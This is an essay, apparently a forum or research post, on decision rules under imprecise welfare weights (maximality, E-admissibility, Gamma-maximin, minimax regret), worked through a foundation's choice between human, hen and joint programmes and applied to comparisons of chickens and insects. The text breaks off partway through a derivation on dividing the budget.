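A forum post called *A note against the maximality rule* objects to maximality on related grounds. It argues that someone who puts a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 has in effect replaced the range with its two ends, because only the ends affect the verdict. The post likens searching for an extreme scenario that keeps each option from being ruled out to motivated reasoning, because the search ignores how likely the scenarios are.

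Only the ends of the range matter when two options are compared, but this follows from linearity. The complaint about likelihood is harder to answer. Measuring how much of the range favours each programme does not answer it, because the result depends on the unit of account. With hen weights between 0.02 and 0.5, the human programme is better than the hen programme over one-sixth of the range. If hens are the unit, the same opinions become human weights between 2 and 50, and the human programme is better over five-sixths of the range. A foundation that finds some weights more likely than others has more information than a weight set can represent, and would do better to use a probability distribution.

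### Compromises that are never best

Supporters of maximality and supporters of E-admissibility disagree mainly about options like the joint programme. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives a simple example. One bet pays 1 unit if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Another pays 1 unit if the event doesn't happen and nothing otherwise. A safe option pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the event is between 0.25 and 0.75.

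The safe option is worth more than the bet on the event if the probability is below 0.4, and more than the bet against it if the probability is above 0.6. So neither bet is better than the safe option at every probability, and maximality permits all three options. But at any probability, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5, so the safe option is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. Gamma-maximin, which ranks options by their worst case, would choose the safe option.

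Levi argues for excluding such options. He says a person who is unsure which probabilities to use should treat every probability they haven't ruled out as permissible, then choose an option that is best by at least one of them. He argues that nobody should choose an option after ruling out every opinion on which it would be best, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling out the possibility that it is true.

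He also complains that maximality is insensitive to how good a compromise is. He considers a choice between betting on an event, betting against it, and declining both bets. In the first version, each bet wins $55 or loses $45. In the second, each wins $45 or loses $55. In the first version, at least one bet has an expected value of $5 or more whatever the event's probability, so declining both is never best. In the second, declining both is best if the probability is close to a half. E-admissibility permits declining both only in the second version, while maximality permits it in both versions.

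Suppose the foundation saved money by running the two operations together, so that the joint programme yielded 10% more than half of each separate programme instead of 10% less. At a hen weight of 0.1, it would then be worth 110 human units, compared with 100 for each of the others, and it would be the best option at weights between about 0.082 and 0.122. E-admissibility would therefore now permit the joint programme. Maximality permits it whether it yields 10% more or 10% less.

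In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) distinguishes good compromises from bad ones. In his example, one leader prefers to stay in a war, another prefers to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. Each leader's favourite option scores 1 and least favourite scores 0. If the phased withdrawal scores less than 0.5 with both leaders, Levi calls it "second worst", and no weighted average of their opinions can make it the best option. If it scores at least 0.5 with both, some weighted average does. The joint programme is second worst by this measure, because it scores 0.425 at hen weights of both 0.02 and 0.5. It is worth 54 on a scale from 20 to 100 at the first weight, and 270 on a scale from 100 to 500 at the second.

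Under any probability distribution over the weights, at least one of the other two programmes has a higher expected value than the joint programme. This is because the joint programme is worth 90% of their average at every weight, so its expected value is also 90% of the average of theirs. The case for choosing it is therefore weaker than the case for buying insurance, which can be wise even for people who turn out not to need it, because they can usually point to probabilities that make the insurance worthwhile.

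Bradley nevertheless prefers maximality. If a diner would be content to order steak when the only alternative is fish, and also when it is chicken, it seems that steak should be acceptable when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility violates this principle, which Bradley calls union consistency. It would permit the foundation to choose the joint programme if the only alternative were the human programme, and also if it were the hen programme, but not when all three are available.

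The foundation's two reasons for accepting the joint programme can't both be true, unlike the diner's two judgements about steak, so the violation is less odd than it looks. The joint programme is worth more than the human programme only if the hen weight is above 0.122, and more than the hen programme only if it is below 0.082. A supporter of the joint programme would have to change their mind about hens depending on which rival they were arguing against. Levi accepts the violation for a slightly different reason. He thinks choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit a person to the claim that it is best by every standard they allow, so a pairwise choice need not carry over to a larger menu.

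Bradley also draws a weaker conclusion from maximality's verdicts than Levi does. He treats being unbeaten as necessary for a reasonable choice but not sufficient, so permitting the joint programme does not mean endorsing it. The foundation would need some further reason to pick it. This reading makes maximality easier to defend but less useful, since the foundation still has to choose which of three programmes to fund.

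There is also a political reason to keep the joint programme, which is that it might be the only option staff could agree on. Staff who think hens matter very little prefer it to the hen programme, by 54 to 20, and staff who think hens matter a lot prefer it to the human programme, by 270 to 100. However, each side would expect to do better by tossing a coin between the two separate programmes, with expected totals of 60 and 300 instead of 54 and 270. The joint programme would have to offer something the totals don't include, such as the certainty that both humans and hens get some help.

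Mathematics can't settle which rule is better, but it can show what each one requires. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each rule, so anyone who accepts all the conditions for a rule is committed to it. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin 2018) proposes an intermediate criterion, which lets the decision-maker set how far a maximal option may depart from E-admissibility. One could measure the joint programme's departure by the gap of about 0.04 between the hen weights it needs against its two rivals. But choosing how large a gap to tolerate would add another arbitrary number, and the size of this gap depends on the unit of account.

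For the foundation, the case for dropping the joint programme seems stronger. The foundation considered the programme only for the total value it would produce, and no weight in the range makes that value the highest among the options.

### When options can be mixed

The dispute matters less if the foundation can divide its money. Suppose each separate programme's benefits are proportional to its funding. Splitting the budget evenly between them then produces 50 human units and 500 hen units, compared with 45 and 450 from the joint programme. The even split is better at every weight, so maximality also rules out the joint programme when the split is an option.

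| Option | Total at hen weight 0.02 | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint programme | 54 | 90 | 270 |
| Half the budget to each separate programme | 60 | 100 | 300 |

An uneven split also beats the joint programme throughout the range, provided the hen programme gets between 42.5% and 57.5% of the budget. Below 42.5%, the split does worse than the joint programme at a hen weight of 0.5. Above 57.5%, it does worse at a hen weight of 0.02.

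As Schervish and colleagues restate Walley's theorem, maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options when every mixture of the available options is also available and the set of probabilities is closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary. A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The foundation's range from 0.02 to 0.5 is convex, and it is also closed if it includes both end points.

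The theorem works because an option that is never best loses to something at every weight, though possibly to different rivals at different weights. The joint programme loses to the human programme when the hen weight is low and to the hen programme when it is high. If the weight set is closed and convex, a fixed mixture of the rivals beats the option at every weight. Maximality then removes the option in a pairwise comparison with that mixture. In the coin example, Troffaes finds a mixture that beats the fixed payment. Taking the tails bet with a probability of 20% and the hedge with a probability of 80% is worth 2.40 on average whichever way the coin lands, while the fixed payment is worth 2.35.

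The theorem can fail if the set of probabilities is missing a single boundary point. Schervish and colleagues construct a set of probabilities for three possible states and an option that can tie for best at only one point, on the edge of the set. The option is E-admissible if the set includes that point. If the point is left out, the option is never best, but no mixture beats it everywhere, because it comes arbitrarily close to a tie. A foundation can avoid this problem by including the endpoints of its ranges. Doing so has no drawback, since a foundation that accepts a hen weight of 0.4999 has no reason to reject 0.5.

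Whether mixtures are available is a practical matter. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that they are. Levi considers their availability the exception, and observes that if every mixture were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Funders can mix options more easily than most decision-makers, because they can usually divide money. But a programme may need a minimum budget to hire a team or run a campaign, and half the money might then produce much less than half the benefit. The foundation could still pick one programme at random, which gives the same expected totals as an even split, although only one group would get any help.

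If neither a split nor a lottery is possible, the fact that a mixture would beat the joint programme is a weak argument against it. Bradley asks why it should matter that an option would be a bad choice if more options were available. But E-admissibility excludes the joint programme without relying on mixtures, because at each weight at least one of the other available options is better.

### Gaps in the weight set

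Walley's theorem also requires the set of weights to be convex, so it does not cover a set of separate points. If the foundation accepts only two theories, one giving hens a weight of 0.02 and the other 0.5, adding the weights in between would not change which options are maximal, but it can change which are E-admissible.

Suppose the foundation receives a fourth proposal, worth 70 human units and 600 hen units.

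| Option | Total at hen weight 0.02 | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human programme | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hen programme | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Fourth proposal | 82 | 130 | 370 |

The fourth proposal is the best option at every hen weight between 0.05 and 0.175, so it is E-admissible for the full range. If the weight set contains only 0.02 and 0.5, it is not E-admissible, because the human programme is better at 0.02 and the hen programme is better at 0.5. It is maximal in both cases. (It also beats the joint programme at every weight, so maximality would now remove the joint programme even if the foundation couldn't split its budget.)

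The two rules still disagree here if the budget can be split between the human and hen programmes. A split beats the fourth proposal at a hen weight of 0.02 only if it gives the hen programme less than 22.5% of the money, and at a weight of 0.5 only if it gives the hen programme more than 67.5%. No split does both, so the proposal stays maximal, even though it is best at neither weight.

It seems harsh to exclude an option that achieves 82 out of 100 on one theory and 370 out of 500 on the other. On Levi's scale, it scores 0.775 at one end and 0.675 at the other, which makes it a good compromise. Levi thinks such options should be permissible, and he uses this to argue for requiring convexity. He argues that if two sets of probabilities are both acceptable, so is every weighted average of them, because an average preserves every comparison on which the two agree. Ruling out the averages would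 mean being less open-minded for no good reason.

Part of his argument rests on the claim that probability judgements are neither true nor false, so two of them can't exclude everything in between as two rival factual claims can. The same may not be true of welfare weights. If there is a fact about how intensely hens feel, and only two theories could be right about it, then a weight halfway between the ones they imply is wrong.

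There is still a reason to fill the gap. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the hen weight is 0.02 and 20% confident that it is 0.5. In human units, the expected hen weight is 0.116, and the fourth proposal has an expected value of about 140, compared with 116 for the hen programme and 100 for the human programme. Every point between 0.02 and 0.5 corresponds to some division of confidence between the two theories. A foundation that can't say how confident it is in each theory therefore has reason to accept the whole range, even though it thinks every weight inside the gap is false. Only someone who refuses to assign the theories even imprecise probabilities has reason to leave the gap open.

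Some supporters of E-admissibility do not accept convexity as a general requirement. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Joseph Kadane, Levi's co-authors on the three-option example, allow sets of probabilities with gaps, and they see E-admissibility's sensitivity to the gaps as an advantage. They note in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* that choosing by E-admissibility distinguishes between any two different sets of probabilities.

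When people disagree about both facts and values, averaging each separately can also favour an option that none of them prefers. Suppose the hen programme yields 1,000 hen units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One adviser gives it a 90% chance of success and puts the hen weight at 0.1, while another gives it a 30% chance and puts the weight at 0.3. Both conclude that it is worth 90 human units, so both prefer the human programme, which is worth 100. But if the foundation averages the two chances and the two weights separately, it gets a 60% chance and a weight of 0.2, which makes the hen programme worth 120 human units, more than the human programme.

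Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that no true average of two such positions can preserve everything the advisers agree about. Levi replies that the foundation should consider all four combinations of the advisers' opinions instead of just two. In the two added combinations, the hen programme would be worth 270 (a 90% chance and a weight of 0.3) or 30 (a 30% chance and a weight of 0.1). On Levi's view, the foundation need not respect the advisers' shared preference for the human programme, because they reach it from opposite judgements on both the chance and the weight. If the foundation has more confidence in each adviser's overall assessment than in its separate parts, it would be better to keep the two positions whole and accept a set with a gap.

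## Choosing by worst case, best case or regret

Maximality leaves the foundation with all three programmes, and E-admissibility leaves it with two. Gamma-maximin, Gamma-maximax, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret each give every option a single score and pick the option with the best one. Unless options tie for the best score, these rules leave the foundation with one programme, however wide its range of hen weights.

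### How the four rules work

Gamma-maximin scores an option by its lowest total over the weight set $W$ and chooses the option for which that figure is highest:

$$\max_a \, \min_{w \in W} V_w(a).$$

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case approach between 1939 and 1950 for people who know nothing about the probabilities, as Weber (2022) recounts in *Relatively robust decisions*. Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good adapted it in the early 1950s for people who know something about them. The gamma in the name stands for the set of probability distributions that remain possible. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) points out that a society could use the same idea with a set of welfare weights. The rule is utilitarian if the set contains only one combination of weights, and depends only on the worst-off person's utility if the set contains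 every combination that adds up to 1.

Gamma-maximax scores an option by its highest total instead. Denœux describes the two rules as extreme pessimism and extreme optimism. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of them, with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of pessimism:

$$\alpha \min_{w \in W} V_w(a) + (1-\alpha) \max_{w \in W} V_w(a).$$

Minimax regret comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1951. An option's regret at a given weight is the amount by which it falls short of the best available option at that weight. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

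$$\min_a \, \max_{w \in W} \left[ \max_b V_w(b) - V_w(a) \right].$$

An option's regret depends on which other options are available, so adding a programme for AI systems could change the regrets of the other three programmes. The worst-case and best-case rules score each option separately.

| Option | Lowest total (human units) | Highest total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human programme | 100 | 100 | 400 |
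| Hen programme | 20 | 500 | 80 |
| Joint programme | 54 | 270 | 230 |

Gamma-maximin picks the human programme, while Gamma-maximax and minimax regret pick the hen programme. The human programme's maximum regret is 400, at a hen weight of 0.5, where the hen programme would have produced 500. The hen programme's maximum regret is 80, at a hen weight of 0.02, where it produces 20 and the human programme 100. The Hurwicz rule picks the hen programme if $\alpha$ is below five-sixths and the human programme if it is above, but never the joint programme.

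### What can be said for each rule

Gamma-maximin is attractive because it offers a guarantee. Troffaes compares it to a game against nature, in which nature picks the probabilities that hurt the player most. No opponent picks the welfare weight of hens to harm the foundation, so the comparison explains what the rule does but gives no reason to follow it. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to worst-case reasoning, which is that it depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, regardless of how low they are.

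Gamma-maximin is most persuasive when an option might do harm. Suppose the human programme improved people's diets by supplying chicken meat, and this harmed hens by 300 hen units. The programme would then be worth 94 human units at a hen weight of 0.02 but −50 at 0.5. The hen programme is worth at least 20 at any weight in the range, so Gamma-maximin would now rank it above the human programme. A foundation could reasonably want to avoid doing more harm than good on any view it takes seriously.

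Gamma-maximax is harder to defend for spending money, because it ignores every weight except the most favourable one. It makes more sense for deciding which programmes to investigate. Weber complains that focusing on the worst case narrows people's attention and gives them little reason to look for opportunities. The Hurwicz rule considers both the best and worst cases, but the foundation could not use evidence about hens to determine $\alpha$, which sets the balance between them.

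Minimax regret is more plausible as a sensible compromise. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on decisions with incomplete data, presents it as one way to interpret choosing an option that works uniformly well. The rule does not count a low total against an option if nothing else would have done better in the same circumstances. In human units, the foundation loses at most 80 by funding the hen programme and at most 400 by funding the human programme, so funding the hen programme seems prudent because it avoids the bigger possible mistake.

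All four rules respect maximality, since an option that loses to a rival at every weight also gets a worse score than that rival. Not all of them respect E-admissibility. In the coin example from Troffaes, Gamma-maximin and minimax regret both choose the fixed payment of 2.35, even though it is not the best option at any probability. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) contains a similar example, in which no assignment of probabilities would lead someone to choose the option that minimax regret picks.

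Gamma-maximin also violates the independence principle. In the example from Schervish and colleagues, it ranks the safe 0.4 above betting for or against the event. But tossing a coin to choose between the bets is worth 0.5 whatever the event's probability, so Gamma-maximin ranks the coin toss above the safe option. This is reasonable if the aim is to hedge, but it causes problems for someone who makes a series of decisions.

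### The single weight behind each choice

In the running case, the decisive rules amount to picking one hen weight and choosing the programme with the highest total at that weight. Every programme's total either rises with the hen weight or stays the same, so it is lowest at 0.02 and highest at 0.5. Gamma-maximin therefore gives the same answer as assuming a hen weight of 0.02, and Gamma-maximax the same answer as assuming 0.5. The Hurwicz rule is equivalent to using a weight of $0.02\alpha + 0.5(1-\alpha)$, which equals the crossover weight of 0.1 when $\alpha$ is five-sixths.

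Minimax regret uses the midpoint when there are just two options. If the hen weight lies between $l$ and $u$, the human programme's largest regret is $1{,}000u - 100$ and the hen programme's is $100 - 1{,}000l$. The hen programme has the smaller regret if

$$\frac{l+u}{2} > 0.1,$$

which is the condition for it to be better at the midpoint of the range. The midpoint here is 0.26, so minimax regret favours the hens. (With three or more options, the rule doesn't always agree with the midpoint.)

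The foundation used a range because it could not justify a single weight, but these rules return to a single weight without justifying it. Their choices also depend heavily on the endpoints, which are often the least certain part of the range. Raising the lowest hen weight from 0.02 to 0.12 switches Gamma-maximin's choice from the human programme to the hen programme. Under maximality, new evidence that narrows the range in this way can only remove options, but as Troffaes notes, Gamma-maximin and Gamma-maximax lack this property.

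The midpoint depends on the unit of account, as the foundation found when it first tried to use a midpoint. The lowest and highest totals also depend on the unit.

### Changing the unit of account

Now suppose the foundation fixes the hen's weight at 1. The same opinions put the human weight between 2 and 50.

| Option | Lowest total (hen units) | Highest total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
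| Human programme | 200 | 5,000 | 800 |
| Hen programme | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Joint programme | 540 | 2,700 | 2,300 |

Gamma-maximin now picks the hen programme, while Gamma-maximax and minimax regret pick the human programme. All three choices have reversed, although nothing about the beings or the programmes has changed. The Hurwicz rule also reverses, and now picks the human programme if $\alpha$ is below five-sixths and the hen programme if it is above.

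The reversal is symmetrical because the crossover weight of 0.1 is five times the lowest hen weight and one-fifth of the highest. In human units, the human programme is worth 100 and the hen programme between 20 and 500. In hen units, the hen programme is worth 1,000 and the human programme between 200 and 5,000. The weight set and the yields therefore give the foundation no reason to favour either programme, so a rule that picks one must depend on the choice of unit.

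A short proof shows which rules have this problem. Let $c(w)$ be the number of new units that equal one old unit at the point $w$. This number is always positive. The new total of option $a$ is $c(w)V_w(a)$, so the difference between two options becomes

$$c(w)V_w(a) - c(w)V_w(b) = c(w)\left[V_w(a) - V_w(b)\right].$$

The difference keeps its sign, so the options stay in the same order at each weight. Maximality and E-admissibility depend only on this order, so they can't be affected.

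The decisive rules compare totals or regrets at different weights, and $c(w)$ can vary between those weights. Switching from human to hen units multiplies every total by 50 at a hen weight of 0.02, but by 2 at a weight of 0.5. The hen programme's regret of 80 at the lower weight therefore becomes 4,000, while the human programme's regret of 400 at the higher weight becomes 800. If $c(w)$ were the same at every weight, as it is when converting days into hours, changing units would not affect any rule's answer.

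Interval dominance also compares totals at different weights, which is why its verdict on the joint programme changed with the unit.

Gamma-maximin does always rank an option that could never do net harm above one that could, whichever unit is used. A total that is negative in human units is also negative in hen units, so an option that could do net harm has a negative lowest total in every unit. This supports using the rule to avoid harm, but it doesn't help in choosing between programmes that all do some good.

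### Earlier work on the problem

Decision analysts have found the same problem when people compare options on several criteria without knowing the exact weights. In *Lectio Praecursoria*, a talk introducing his doctoral thesis, Punkka (2013) explains that measuring overall value requires fixing the values of two reference options, and that this choice expresses no preference. But the choice can reverse the recommendations of many published rules, including maximin, though it does not change which options dominate others.

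Wilson's *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* gives an example of a company choosing between two versions of a product. Version A has a reputation score of 20 and earns €2 per unit sold, while version B has a score of 44 and earns €1. The company knows only roughly how to weigh reputation against profit, and Wilson scales the two weights to add up to 1. If the company measures profit in euros, the largest regret is 4 for version A and 1 for version B. If it measures profit in cents, the figures are about 19 and 100, so the minimax regret choice switches from B to A.

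Making the weights add up to 1 amounts to measuring value in bundles that contain one unit of each good, so it isn't a neutral choice. Other conventions are possible. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), for instance, discusses regret over weights whose squares add up to 1.

The foundation could make the joint programme look best by measuring value in bundles of 1 human unit and 10 hen units. The joint programme yields 45 human units and 450 hen units, so it is worth exactly 45 bundles at every weight. The human programme is worth about 83 bundles at a hen weight of 0.02 and about 17 at 0.5, while the hen programme is worth about 17 at 0.02 and about 83 at 0.5. Gamma-maximin therefore picks the joint programme. Minimax regret does too, because the joint programme's largest regret is about 38 bundles, compared with about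 67 for each of the others.

| Rule | Human units | Hen units | Bundles of 1 human and 10 hen units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Human | Hen | Joint |
| Gamma-maximax | Hen | Human | Human and hen tie |
| Minimax regret | Hen | Human | Joint |
| Maximality | All three | All three | All three |
| E-admissibility | Human and hen | Human and hen | Human and hen |

Gamma-maximin favours options whose benefits most resemble the unit of measurement, because their totals vary least across the possible welfare weights. Similarly, someone who keeps accounts in euros will regard euros as safe and dollars as risky. A saver in France has a good reason to count in euros, because their bills are in euros. The foundation would need a comparable reason to count in human units. Its guarantee of at least 100 human units means only that the human programme yields 100 human units, and the hen programme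 is equally certain to yield 1,000 hen units.

### Why probabilities hide the problem

The same thing could happen with probabilities if people used a strange enough unit. In the coin example, someone could measure each option in tickets that pay 1 if the coin lands heads, by dividing its expected value by the chance of heads, which is between 28% and 70%. The bet on heads, which pays 4, would always be worth 4 tickets, while the fixed payment of 2.35 would be worth anything from about 3.4 to 8.4 tickets. Gamma-maximin would then choose the bet on heads instead of the fixed payment.

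Nobody does this, because there is an obvious alternative: a ticket that pays 1 however the coin lands. The probabilities of heads and tails add up to 1, so the ticket has an expected value of 1 whatever the probability of heads, which makes it a natural unit. Using it this way also depends on the assumption, which Troffaes makes explicitly, that all payoffs are on a fixed utility scale that doesn't vary with the outcome, so that a payoff of 1 on heads is as good as a payoff of 1 on tails.

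Welfare weights have no equivalent of the ticket that always pays 1. A unit of human welfare has the same value under every set of weights being considered only if the foundation has already decided to measure value in those units.

### Are human units special?

One could reply that welfare should be measured in human units because people know welfare from their own case. Someone who has broken a leg knows how bad it is for a person, but not how bad it is for a hen. On this view, the value of a human unit is fixed, and only the value of a hen unit is uncertain. Totals in human units would then show what is at stake at each weight, and the human programme really would be the safe choice.

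This is a good argument if the foundation's only doubt is how intensely hens feel, but some of the doubt may be about people. Suppose that two theories of welfare assign the same value to sparing a hen a year in a cage. One counts only pleasure and pain. The other also counts friendship and knowledge, so it gives the benefits of the human programme five times as much value. The hen weight could then be 0.5 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second, even though the value of the hen unit is fixed and the theories differ only about the humans.

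A foundation with both kinds of doubt would have to specify how the value of each unit varies from one view to another. A range for the ratio between the units doesn't include that information, and if the weights are indeterminate, there may be no fact about it. The argument from our own case also doesn't settle which rule to use, because Gamma-maximin and minimax regret still pick different programmes in human units.

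Another possible unit is the smallest difference in welfare that a being can notice. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that just perceivable increments of pleasure should count equally for everyone, and Argenziano and Gilboa defend a version of this for people. They argue that it explains why a young athlete should carry an old man's heavy bag, since carrying it would lower the athlete's welfare by very few noticeable steps and the old man's by many.

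However, applying Edgeworth's proposal to hens would set the exact ratio between hens and people as well as the unit, so the foundation would no longer need a range. The foundation would also have to assume that a noticeable step matters equally in every species, which the acuity problem calls into question.

### Putting each view on its own scale

Another reply is to compare how well an option does relative to what is possible at each weight, instead of comparing absolute amounts across weights. The conversion factor $c(w)$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

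Weber's version divides an option's payoff by the best available payoff and chooses the option whose lowest ratio is highest. He illustrates it with three actions and three states of the world.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest share of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 | 8 | 1/12 |
| Second | 7 | 6 | 32 | 1/3 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 96 | 1/12 |

Maximin picks the first action, Weber's rule the second and minimax regret the third. The second action is not the best in any of the three states. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (Weber 2025) extends Weber's rule to unknown weights, partly because rules that use absolute amounts would usually give different results if the units of a criterion changed.

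In the running case, the human and hen programmes could each produce as little as 20% of the best available total. The joint programme always produces at least 54%, so Weber's rule picks it in every unit. This is the strongest argument for the joint programme so far, and it might convince someone who wants to do reasonably well on every view, even though the joint programme is never the best option.

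The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the foundation includes its existing grants in every option's total, and these produce 1,000 human units whatever it decides now. The lowest ratios become about 73% for the human programme, 93% for the hen programme and 85% for the joint programme, so the rule switches to the hen programme. If the existing grants produced 10,000 hen units instead, the rule would switch to the human programme. The foundation could reasonably count only the effects of the present decision, which makes doing nothing the zero point, but the result depends heavily on that convention.

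In *Scale-Invariant Variations of Max Regret*, Wilson (2024) avoids relying on the zero point by dividing regret by a range of utility values. One version divides by the gap between the best and worst options at each weight. An option then scores 0 at weights where it is the best and 1 where it is the worst, and adding the same benefit to every option doesn't change the scores.

This version doesn't help the foundation choose, because all three programmes have a maximum score of 1. Each is the worst at some hen weight: the human programme at 0.5, the hen programme at 0.02, and the joint programme at 0.1, where it produces 90 and the others 100. Adding the option of doing nothing, which produces zero at every weight and which nobody would choose, breaks the tie. The joint programme's maximum score falls to 0.46 and the others' to 0.8, so the rule selects the joint programme.

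In *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties*, Wilson (2025) proves that this version has other good properties, such as that improving an option never makes its own score worse. But he also describes other scales that are independent of the unit, and they lead to different choices, so the foundation would still have to make an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing by the average regret of all three programmes makes the human and hen programmes tie ahead of the joint one. Dividing by the sum of each criterion's separate range at the given weights favours the joint programme.

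### Keeping the verdicts that hold in every unit

The foundation could instead accept that the rules depend on the unit, and act on a verdict only if it holds in every unit. Wilson similarly recommends calculating the highest and lowest values that an option's largest regret can take over a reasonable range of scales. He compares this to how statisticians test a conclusion against several prior distributions.

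Few of Gamma-maximin's recommendations pass this test. In a choice between a programme that helps only people and one that helps only hens, the rule applied in human units picks the hen programme only if it is better at the lowest hen weight, and therefore at every weight. In hen units, it picks the human programme only if that one is better at every weight. The rule therefore picks the same programme in both units only when that programme is better at every weight, in which case maximality already selects it.

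Minimax regret does better. When welfare is measured in human units, it picks the hen programme if the crossover weight is below 0.26, the midpoint of the hen weights, and the human programme if it is above. In hen units, the threshold is 1/26, or about 0.038, because the midpoint of the human weights is 26. Minimax regret therefore makes the same choice in both units if the crossover weight is below 0.038 or above 0.26. In those cases, it also makes that choice when welfare is measured in any bundle of human and hen units.

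With the human programme fixed at 100 human units, the hen programme would win this test if it yielded more than 2,600 hen units and lose if it yielded fewer than about 385. Under maximality, it would win only above 5,000 and lose only below 200. Minimax regret can therefore settle some choices that maximality leaves open, whichever of the two units is used. One could still object that the evidence gives the foundation no reason to minimise its largest regret.

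The actual hen programme yields 1,000 hen units, so minimax regret doesn't settle the running case. The foundation could still report ranking intervals, which *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models* proposes. A ranking interval gives the best and worst position an option can take over the whole weight set, and it is the same whichever unit is used. The human and hen programmes can each come anywhere from first to third, and the joint programme can come second or third. Punkka says these intervals are not decision rules, but they would show the foundation's board what its opinions about hens imply before anyone chooses a unit.

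## Checking how much guidance remains

The verdicts of maximality and E-admissibility don't depend on the unit of account, but they can leave much of the choice undecided. The foundation can calculate how much in a few lines of arithmetic before it pays for more research on hens or looks for an additional rule.

### The crossover test

Suppose two options each help a single group. One yields $H$ human units and the other $A$ animal units, so their crossover weight is $H/A$. If the animal's weight lies between $l$ and $u$, the verdict is

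$$
\begin{cases}
\text{only the animal option is permissible} & \text{if } H/A < l \\
\text{both options are permissible} & \text{if } l \le H/A \le u \\
\text{only the human option is permissible} & \text{if } H/A > u.
\end{cases}
$$

Maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options here, because an option that is at least as good as the only alternative at some weight is best, or tied for best, at that weight.

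The human and hen programmes do equally well at a hen weight of 0.1, so the range from 0.02 to 0.5 leaves both options open. The hen programme would be better across the whole range if either its yield or the lowest hen weight rose more than fivefold. The yields that leave the choice open always span a factor of $u/l$, which is 25 here, so better cost estimates that move a yield by 20 or 30% will seldom settle the choice.

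Imprecise weights affect only comparisons between different kinds of beings. If two programmes both help hens, the hen weight multiplies both yields, so 1,000 hen units beat 600 at any positive weight. The foundation can therefore find the best programme for each group, then run the crossover test only on those.

The test also works on the assumptions used to derive a weight. In a forum thread, *Discussions of P(sentience) of small animals miss the point*, one commenter assumes that an animal's welfare range is proportional to its number of neurons raised to some power, and considers any power from 0 to 2 reasonable. With a power of 0, every species has the same welfare range, and a programme for more humane slaughter of shrimp is 1.68 million times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. With a power of 2, it is 0.00000168 times as cost-effective. Equal increases in the power divide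 this ratio by equal factors, so the programme and the charities are equally cost-effective at a power of about 1.04, close to the middle of the range. Anyone who accepts the commenter's range of powers would have to exclude nearly half of it to conclude that one option is more cost-effective.

### Chickens and insects

According to a figure that *The acuity problem* takes from Clatterbuck, farmed insects come before chickens if a chicken's welfare range is less than about 8.5 times an insect's. This ratio is also a crossover weight, the one for a chicken when an insect's weight is set to 1. It implies that a given sum buys about 8.5 times as much welfare for insects as for chickens, when each animal's welfare is measured as a fraction of its own range. The figure rests on assumptions about how cost-effective it is to help each animal, as well as about welfare ranges.

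Rethink Priorities has a credence of 0.6 that the welfare ranges of the invertebrates it studied are all within a factor of 100 of those of the farmed vertebrates, assuming hedonism and sentience. If we read this as a chicken weight of between 1 and 100 insect units, the crossover falls well inside the range. Helping insects would be better at every weight in the range only if the money bought more than 100 insect units for each chicken unit, about 12 times what the threshold implies. A credence of 0.6 also leaves a substantial chance of ratios outside that range.

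Single best estimates don't settle the matter either. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives both means and medians for the two animals. Going by the medians, a chicken counts for about 23 times as much as a black soldier fly, an insect that people farm for animal feed, and chickens come first. Going by the means, the ratio is about 7.4 and insects come first. (The comparison is rough, because these figures allow for the chance that an animal is not sentient, while *The acuity problem* applies the threshold to animals that it assumes are sentient.)

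Doubt about sentience alone can make the range of welfare weights wide. Clatterbuck says in a forum comment that she would entertain probabilities of sentience from 0.75 to 1 for chickens and from 0.05 to 0.75 for shrimp. Even if a sentient shrimp had the same welfare range as a chicken, a chicken could count for 1 to 20 times as much as a shrimp.

### Dividing the budget

Let $h$ be the share of the budget that goes to the human programme, with the rest going to the hens. If benefits are proportional to funding, the total is

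$$V_w(h) = 100h + 1{,}000w(1-h).$$

Moving a further share $d$ of the budget from hens to humans changes the total by $d(100 - 1{,}000w)$, which is a gain if the hen weight $w$ is below 0.1 and a loss if it is above. No split beats another at every weight, so maximality permits every split, including giving the whole budget to humans or to hens. E-admissibility also permits every split, but only because they all tie for best at a hen weight of exactly 0.1. If the foundation's weight set contained just two theories, with hen weights of 0.02 and 0.5, E-admissibility would permit only giving the whole budget to humans or giving it all to hens.

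Constant returns are a fair assumption for a small donor, whose gift hardly changes what the next dollar can do. A large foundation is more likely to run out of its best opportunities. Suppose that benefits grow with the square root of funding, so that half the budget produces 71% of what the whole budget would. The total is then

$$V_w(h) = 100\sqrt{h} + 1{,}000w\sqrt{1-h}.$$

At the best split, moving a little money either way makes no difference, so the marginal benefits are equal:

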